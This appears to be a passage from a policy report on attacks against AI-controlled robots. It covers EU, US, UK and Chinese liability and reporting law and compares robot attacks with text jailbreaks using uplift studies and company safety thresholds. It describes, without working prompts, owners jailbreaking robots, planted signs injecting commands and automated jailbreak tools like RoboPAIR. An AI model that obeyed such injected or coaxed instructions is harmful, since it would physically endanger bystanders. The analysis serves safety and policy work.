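The regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry, explains that software with a safety function must store data each time it makes a decision. These records could help investigators after an injury, but because they cover the safety system's decisions, they may not show who was steering the robot.

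Makers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This wouldn't cover every AI-driven robot. For example, if a planner chooses the tasks while conventional software stops the robot near people, the planner isn't performing the safety function. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) also learn during development but don't change after sale, and it is unsettled whether they count as "self-evolving".

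The regulation exempts some household appliances that other EU laws cover, according to iTeh, a distributor of technical standards. A robot vacuum fits the exemption fairly well, but a humanoid that cooks, carries things and climbs stairs is harder to classify, and no court has ruled on it. An exempt robot would still have to meet the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which requires appropriate protection against malicious outsiders where an attack could make a product unsafe.

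### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which originally included some AI safety components in machinery. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the Act where almost none of those requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this means that manufacturers in principle don't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

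The change matters for attacks on robots because the AI Act's high-risk requirements deal with weaknesses specific to AI. They include protection against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model fail, which could include some planted signs. The Commission must reflect these requirements in the new machinery rules, but nobody knows yet how specific the rules will be. The rules will also cover only high-risk AI, so they may not apply to a planner with no safety role.

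Until then, makers have little detailed guidance. Harmonised standards are technical standards that a company can follow to show that it complies with EU law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that until these standards appear, makers must still assess risks using current technical standards. To avoid liability, it said, they should also consider the state of science and technology. Sárosi found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology, which makes this difficult for humanoids.

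### The duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It also covers the maker's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions. A server that lets owners steer their robot vacuums from an app therefore counts as part of the product. This matters because the DJI and Energize Lab flaws were in cloud services.

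Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has had to report it through a single online platform, which Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, described as live by 14 September. The reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

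- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and submit a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification. In both cases they have to inform affected users, and the authorities can do so if a manufacturer is too slow. This duty also covers robots that were on sale before it began.

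Many of the robot flaws described earlier would not have triggered a compulsory report. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor abused it without the system owner's permission. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on their own robot aren't malicious and have the owner's permission, but they or the maker can report the flaw voluntarily.

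The definition also seems to exclude owners who jailbreak their own robots. A manufacturer that learned an owner had jailbroken a robot to make it attack a visitor might have no duty to report an exploited flaw, even though the visitor never consented. The manufacturer might still have to report the attack as a severe incident, but this is untested.

From 11 December 2027, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings, fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. These duties won't cover robots already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them, so a humanoid bought today may never come under them. Rules for internet-connected radio equipment have applied since August 2025, but they protect networks, personal data and payments rather than physical safety.

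### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A visitor or passer-by can claim as well as the buyer. The directive counts software as a product and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Manufacturers can't limit this liability by contract.

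The new liability rules were originally written to cover products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The old directive covers products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary national laws. If one is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the new directive itself against a private company.

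A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider factors including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the EU directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

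Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that can send updates to its robots therefore stays responsible for longer than the maker of a hammer. The directive doesn't itself require updates, but Recital 31 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act confirms that failing to provide security updates could make a manufacturer liable.

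Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult for someone who knows nothing about the robot's software. The directive helps in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The recitals include a product without legally required logging.
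- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. They would have been useful after an unexplained incident like the kick in Xinjiang.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as Unitree is, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that handled storage and shipping may be liable. Victims normally have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who can be held liable. Claims usually expire ten years after the product went on sale.

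### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law. A victim can usually claim that a product had a manufacturing fault, a defective design or inadequate warnings. A claim over an insecure robot would generally be about defective design, because every unit has the same flaw. Many courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost.

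Judge Learned Hand gave a simple version of this comparison in a 1947 negligence case. A precaution is worth taking if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is its cost, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose a separate speed-limiting circuit costs $50 per robot and would prevent an injury worth $1 million that otherwise has a one in 10,000 chance of happening during the robot's life. The expected harm is $100, so leaving the circuit out would be unreasonable. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is only $10. With so little evidence about how often attackers will try to injure people, experts on each side could easily defend different values of *P*.

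A third party's crime doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, says that a company can remain liable if the risk of such a crime made its conduct careless. Courts have had little chance to apply this to hacked machines that injure people. In *Flynn v. FCA*, owners sued over the flaws behind the Jeep recall. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2022 because the owners had no evidence that the flaws had cost them money. The hackers hadn't injured any owners in the case, so the court didn't have to decide who would pay for an injury.

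The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household products. Companies generally have to notify it within 24 hours of learning of a product defect that could create a substantial hazard. Unlike the European reporting duty, this doesn't require evidence that an attacker has exploited the defect. In 2018 the CPSC used the word "hazardization" for a safe product becoming dangerous through malicious or careless changes to its code, and treated this as a safety problem, separate from privacy. The agency can therefore act against a robot that an intruder could drive into people, but a robot that only leaks video is mainly the responsibility of other agencies.

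Federal law requires employers to protect staff from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration applies this duty to robots, along with rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. Whether a cyberattack on a robot is a "recognised hazard" is untested, though an employer that ignored a published warning about its own robots would have a weak defence. Injured workers usually receive workers' compensation and can't sue their employer for negligence, but they can sue the robot's manufacturer.

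The federal government has also acted against foreign-made machines on national-security grounds. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian software in connected cars, starting with model year 2027. In September 2025 it opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery, which can lead to tariffs or other import restrictions. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones. A ban based on origin could keep out a robot whose maker might secretly control it, but it would not address an American robot with a fixed key. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards in the summer and early autumn of 2026.

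### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates. These rules are much narrower than the EU's. For example, a robot could comply and still have an unencrypted radio link. Injured people can claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old liability directive and doesn't clearly cover software sold by itself. In Northern Ireland, EU machinery law applies under the Windsor Framework, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

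China has concentrated on standards. In early 2026 a committee under its industry ministry published a six-part framework for humanoid and other AI-driven robots, with one part covering safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards, and companies don't break the law by selling a robot before those standards exist. But since September 2021, a binding rule has required makers to report a software flaw in their products to the ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

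### One injury, three attackers

Suppose a household in the EU buys a humanoid robot in February 2027. The robot knocks over a visitor in the hallway, and the visitor breaks a hip. The visitor did nothing wrong and claims compensation under the new directive.

| What caused it | Attacker's liability | Maker's likely liability |
|---|---|---|
| The owner jailbroke the robot | Clear, and the victim knows who it was | Doubtful if the owner meant to hurt the visitor |
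| An intruder used a flaw the maker had not patched | Clear, if anyone finds the intruder | Probable |
| Someone planted a sign for the robot to read | Clear if they meant harm, but they may be hard to find | Arguable |

Under the directive, a third party's act, including an attacker's crime, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the robot also helped cause the damage. The important dispute is therefore whether the robot was defective. No court has yet applied the new rules.

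#### The owner's jailbreak

An owner who deliberately uses a robot to trip a visitor is responsible in much the same way as one who sets a dog on someone. The visitor may recover little money, however, because liability insurance usually excludes deliberate injuries and the owner may not be able to pay. The visitor therefore has a reason to sue the manufacturer as well.

The manufacturer would argue that nobody can expect it to prevent an assault by the robot's owner. The recitals partly support this. They treat misuse as foreseeable if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and give lack of concentration and children's behaviour as examples. They also describe foreseeable use as use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. A deliberate assault is predictable in the sense that some owner will eventually try it, but it isn't lawful.

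The visitor could reply that jailbreaks have been public knowledge since 2024, and that a simple film story shouldn't be enough to make a robot attack somebody. This argument would be stronger if the maker had advertised that its robot refuses to hurt people, because a product's presentation affects what people are entitled to expect. It would be weaker if the owner could have caused the same injury with the joystick, since the maker could argue that better refusals would not have prevented it.

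The visitor has a better case if the owner meant no harm. Suppose the robot refuses to carry a heavy box through the hallway while someone is there, and the owner, in a hurry, talks it into going ahead. People have long bypassed safety features to save time, and the Machinery Regulation requires makers to consider misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A jailbreak for convenience therefore has a fairly good claim to be foreseeable misuse, while one for an assault probably doesn't, though neither point has been tested.

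Replacing the robot's AI model, unlike persuading it, changes the product, so the manufacturer could argue that the replacement caused the defect. A comparable American case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, in which an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court decided in 1980 that the manufacturer was not liable, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. The same court later allowed claims that a manufacturer should have warned users about the danger of removing a guard. Whether a spoken jailbreak counts as an alteration is an open question.

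#### The intruder and the unpatched flaw

This is the visitor's strongest case against the manufacturer. The recitals give a third party exploiting a cybersecurity flaw as their example of an act that shouldn't reduce liability. If the robot left the factory with a fixed key that every unit shares, the defect existed when the household bought it. If an update introduced the flaw later, the manufacturer controlled that update. The visitor could also rely on the Machinery Regulation's requirement for protection against corruption to have the court presume a defect.

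The manufacturer's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the flaw, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence would seldom work for familiar mistakes such as fixed keys and missing logins, and member states can remove it in some circumstances.

The answer is less clear if the manufacturer released a patch and the owner ignored it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for a missing update if it supplied one that the owner failed to install. But the visitor can reply that the robot was already defective when it was sold. If the owner is injured, a court can reduce or refuse compensation because the owner was careless. That carelessness shouldn't count against the visitor, who had no control over the updates and may also have a claim against the owner under national negligence law.

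#### The planted sign

Someone who leaves a sign telling robots to run at people is liable if the visitor can identify them. The manufacturer may also be liable, even if its software worked as designed and nobody broke into it, because the design itself can be defective.

Whether the robot obeyed the sign's text or was deceived by it could matter. People can reasonably expect a robot to ignore orders from a card on the wall, but not to detect every convincing lie. The visitor would therefore have a stronger case if the sign ordered the robot to charge through the hallway than if it falsely said the hallway was closed and empty. Researchers had published successful attacks of this kind by 2025, so a maker selling robots in 2027 could hardly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable.

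The company that supplied the AI model could be liable too. The directive lets a victim claim compensation from the maker of a defective component, including software, as well as from the maker of the finished product, and either may have to pay the full amount. The directive doesn't cover a free open-source model that its developers supplied outside any commercial activity, but it does cover a robot that contains one, so the robot's maker could still be liable. The courts will have to decide whether obeying a sign makes a model defective, given that the same tendency to follow written instructions is useful elsewhere.

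## Whether robot attacks add risk beyond text jailbreaks

AI companies and governments have to decide how much attention to give robot attacks compared with text jailbreaks, which can produce weapon instructions or help with hacking. A court doesn't face this choice because it deals with one injury at a time.

### Ceiling, expected harm and uplift

An attack's harm ceiling is the worst outcome that one success could plausibly cause. Its expected harm weights each possible outcome by its likelihood, and its uplift counts only the harm the attacker could not have caused by other means.

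These measures can rank the same attacks differently. A hijacked home robot that could kill one household has a far lower ceiling than instructions for a contagious pathogen. But the robot may have the higher expected harm if it often hurts people and the instructions almost never lead to a release. The uplift from either attack may be close to zero if the attacker could have used a hammer instead of the robot, or found the instructions in a library.

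An example with invented numbers shows how easily the order changes. Suppose 200 attacks on robots succeed in a country each year, and one in ten seriously injures somebody. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a text jailbreak helps someone cause a disaster with 100,000 victims. For simplicity, every victim counts equally.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Expected victims per year, robot attacks | Expected victims per year, text-aided disaster | Larger |
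|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 | Robots |
| The disaster is ten times as likely | 20 | 100 | Text |
| There are also ten times as many robot attacks | 200 | 100 | Robots |
| As in the row above, but counting only uplift | 20 | 50 | Text |

The last row assumes that attackers would have hurt nine in ten of the robots' victims by other means, and that half the disaster risk would exist without the AI model.

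Experience would do little to show which of the top two rows is right. The chance of twenty years without a disaster is 99.8% if the yearly risk is one in 10,000, and 98% if it is one in 1,000. Robots would injure about 400 people over the same period, so anyone judging by that record would conclude that robots were the greater danger, even if the second row were right.

### Five cases compared

The table below compares five successful attacks. The worst outcomes are rough orders of magnitude, not forecasts. The figure of millions for biological weapons comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers that would make the company restrict a model. Copyability is how easily others can repeat the attack.

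| Case | Worst plausible harm | Steps still needed after the attack succeeds | Copyability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One home robot | A few deaths, for example in a house fire | The robot has to complete the task with someone in reach | The wording or exploit copies easily, but each use needs another robot | Jailbreaks and takeovers of real robots, with no reported injuries |
| One armed or industrial robot | Several deaths, or dozens if an armed robot is in a crowd | Few if the weapon is loaded or workers are close | As above, and such machines are rarer and often behind fences | Laboratory attacks on factory arms; a hobbyist's voice-controlled rifle mount |
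| A hijacked fleet | Perhaps thousands of deaths once strong robots are common, far fewer with today's vacuums and toys | The robots have to be online and near people, and the commands have to work in many different rooms | One flaw can reach every connected robot, but no more robots than exist | Researchers reached thousands of vacuums and toys, but nobody has made a fleet injure people |
| Text that helps with a chemical or biological weapon | Thousands to millions of deaths | Many: materials, equipment, skilled work, production and release | Unlimited, and a contagious pathogen also copies itself | A laboratory trial with novices; ratings by specialists |
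| Text that helps with a cyberattack | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Getting into the target and doing damage there, which an AI agent may be able to do itself | Unlimited until the target's owner fixes the flaw | Tests of AI models' hacking ability; earlier attacks on power grids without AI |

No case is the worst in every column. Weapon instructions could cause the most harm but also require the most further steps, and single robots require the fewest. A hijacked fleet has some of the disadvantages of both for an attacker, because it depends on physical machines and on commands that work in places the attacker has never seen.

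### Why text could be worse

Anyone can copy the prompt used in a robot jailbreak or a text jailbreak, but repeating the harm of a robot jailbreak also requires another robot on which the prompt works. Once a text jailbreak has produced weapon instructions, people can copy and follow them without using the AI model again. One successful text jailbreak can therefore be enough for every later reader, and fixing the model doesn't remove copies already in circulation.

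Some weapons, such as contagious pathogens, also multiply on their own. If each infected person infects two more, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round. An attack in which each hijacked humanoid took over two others would run out of targets in its fifteenth round, even if it could reach all of the roughly 38,000 humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

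This argument applies only to contagious pathogens. Chemical weapons don't pass from person to person in this way, and neither do some biological ones, such as anthrax. To harm more people with these, an attacker has to make and release more material, much as a robot attacker has to reach more robots.

Unlimited copying also matters less if readers could already get the text elsewhere, because another copy gives an attacker almost no extra help. Robey observed in 2024 that targeted internet searches could turn up most of what chatbot jailbreaks produced.

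### From instructions to a working weapon

Attacks on robots are arguably worse than text jailbreaks because little remains to be done once the attack succeeds. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapon instructions still has nearly all of the work to do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model helps with that work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous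 requests and answers, so the second group had roughly what a successful jailbreak would provide.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Of those with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before failing, and a larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

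The models often suggested the wrong materials or DNA sequences, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

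The trial may have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A moderate benefit is quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for novices using those models.

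Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well both groups would do, and most of all how much a model would help.

Models help much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two studies support the view that the physical work involved makes it harder to turn dangerous text into a weapon.

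That barrier may be lower outside the trial, which tested beginners using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. But a real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants.

Newer models give more help to people who already have training. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists planned catastrophic attacks with a version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

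The model also made serious mistakes, such as giving quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors, which fits the novices' difficulties in the laboratory trial. Anthropic had already concluded that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they used it without safeguards.

Robey's observation about internet searches is therefore out of date for the best models, at least when a skilled person is asking. The need for laboratory skill still protects people fairly well from a novice with a jailbreak, but less well from a trained team. It doesn't protect them from a robot attack, which an angry person with no technical training may be able to carry out by talking to the robot.

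### Do AI companies set a threshold for robots?

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and set the level at which each requires stronger safeguards. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | What its thresholds cover | Threshold for robot attacks |
|---|---|---|
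| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up its own development | None |
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; AI that could sabotage important work; automated research | None, though robotics is an example of a field in which automated research could be dangerous |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and loss of human control | None |

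The main reason is probably that the companies set these thresholds for very large disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack through one home robot would do far less harm than either threshold requires.

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the attacker couldn't have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. This last criterion is close to a test of uplift.

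One person's broken hip is immediate harm, but it isn't severe harm in OpenAI's sense. A hijacked fleet might eventually do enough damage to qualify, but it would still fail the "net new" test if the attack, like most known takeovers, needed no recent AI. The victims would be hurt just as badly, but the attack would be a matter more for the robot's maker than for the company that trained the model.

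Google similarly measures uplift against what an attacker could do without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models already offer. By that reasoning, a planner's refusals matter little if the attacker can control the robot directly with a joystick.

The companies may still consider robot attacks harmful, even though they have no threshold for them. OpenAI and Anthropic say that other safety measures cover less severe harms, and Google (2026) lists robotics among the new areas in which it studies risks. Google has also added a lower level for weapons that could do "significant but not severe harm". A company could create a similar level for robots, for example the point at which a model can reliably injure a person with a common home robot.

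Crossing a threshold leads to specific protections. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past its threshold for known weapons but below the one for new weapons. It therefore uses classifiers that check conversations as they happen, pays people to report jailbreaks, and guards the model against theft. With these measures in place, it describes the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible". But a classifier trained to spot questions about pathogens wouldn't flag an instruction telling a robot to put a walking frame in the cupboard.

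### Text that helps people attack robots

Adding the risk from text jailbreaks to the risk from robot attacks would count some harm twice, because a text jailbreak can be the first stage of a robot attack. A jailbroken model can look for flaws in a robot's software, write code to exploit them, or write prompts that jailbreak the robot's planner. RoboPAIR already generates such prompts automatically.

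Current models have the necessary skill. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Robots with fixed keys or no login are much easier targets than well-protected systems.

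Robots therefore fall under an existing threshold, although none of the frameworks has one specifically for them. OpenAI's reasons for the Critical level include the danger of someone hacking military or industrial systems, and a factory's robot arms are an industrial system. Anything that makes Astra harder to misuse for hacking also protects robots, including its resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI reports is significantly better than Sol's.

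Such protection has gaps. Anthropic lets every user of Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, search source code for flaws, which defenders also need to do. An attacker who had a robot's source code might not need a jailbreak to find flaws in it.

Another invented example shows how to avoid counting the overlap twice. Suppose text jailbreaks contribute to 100 injuries a year and robot attacks cause 40, and that 15 injuries belong to both groups because a chatbot helped someone hijack a robot. The total is

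100 + 40 − 15 = 125,

not 140, and robots add 25 injuries to what text jailbreaks already account for. The overlap also affects the value of a defence. Perfect refusals in chatbots would prevent up to 100 injuries, including 15 by robots, if the attackers had no other source of help. Perfectly secure robots would prevent up to 40. A company that claimed credit for 140 prevented injuries after doing both would be overstating its success.

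Text and robots could also be more dangerous together than the sum of their separate risks, because a robot could carry out what the text describes. Most participants in the laboratory trial failed at physical work that a capable laboratory robot might do for them. OpenAI's highest biological threshold already includes a model that, once connected to equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A safety test that examined only the model's answers, or only the robot's ability to hit someone, would miss this danger.

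General-purpose robots still fail at many household tasks, so they would do laboratory work poorly today. But laboratories already have specialised machines that handle liquids precisely, and an attacker might find it easier to misuse one of those than to train a humanoid robot.

### Per attack, today and later

People who say that robot attacks are worse than text jailbreaks may mean that a single successful attack does more harm, that robot attacks do more harm in total now, or that they will in the future. Each claim needs different evidence.

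Whether a successful robot attack is worse than a successful text jailbreak depends on the jailbreak. Many successes of both kinds hurt nobody. Researchers counted an attack as successful when a robot dog walked a metre and sat down, and most people who get a chatbot to describe a weapon probably never try to build one. But a successful attack on a strong robot can injure a person within its reach in seconds. That is probably worse than an ordinary text jailbreak, which mostly yields what a search would find.

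The answer changes for the rare text that gives a capable team the missing information it needs to build a contagious weapon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten successful robot attacks seriously injures one person, an average of 0.1 victims per success. Text jailbreaks would match that average if one success in ten million led to a disaster with a million victims. No trial could measure a probability that small, so the evidence can't support a confident claim about which kind of attack has the higher average.

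Text jailbreaks probably pose a greater total risk than robot attacks today. Far more people use chatbots than live with a robot strong enough to injure them, and none of the best-known attacks on robots led to a reported injury. Criminals also already carry out cyberattacks for money, so help with hacking can increase the damage without anyone needing a new motive. Cyberattacks support this conclusion more than biological weapons do, because the laboratory trial found little benefit to beginners for the latter. The conclusion is also partly a judgement, because a company's thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how much harm people have done with it.

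The order could change as robots become stronger, more common and better at their tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. The company kept strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity in the general version of the same model. If such safeguards hold while robots spread without equivalent ones, robots will account for a growing share of the total risk.

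The number of people an attacker could harm through a fleet also grows with every strong robot added to it, whereas weapon instructions could already harm millions. Suppose one maker eventually has a million humanoids in homes, all accepting updates signed with the same key. An attacker who stole the key and used the robots to gravely injure one person in every 300 homes would have about 3,300 victims, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the maker had split the robots evenly among 100 separately protected keys, an attacker who stole one key would have about 33 victims at the same rate.
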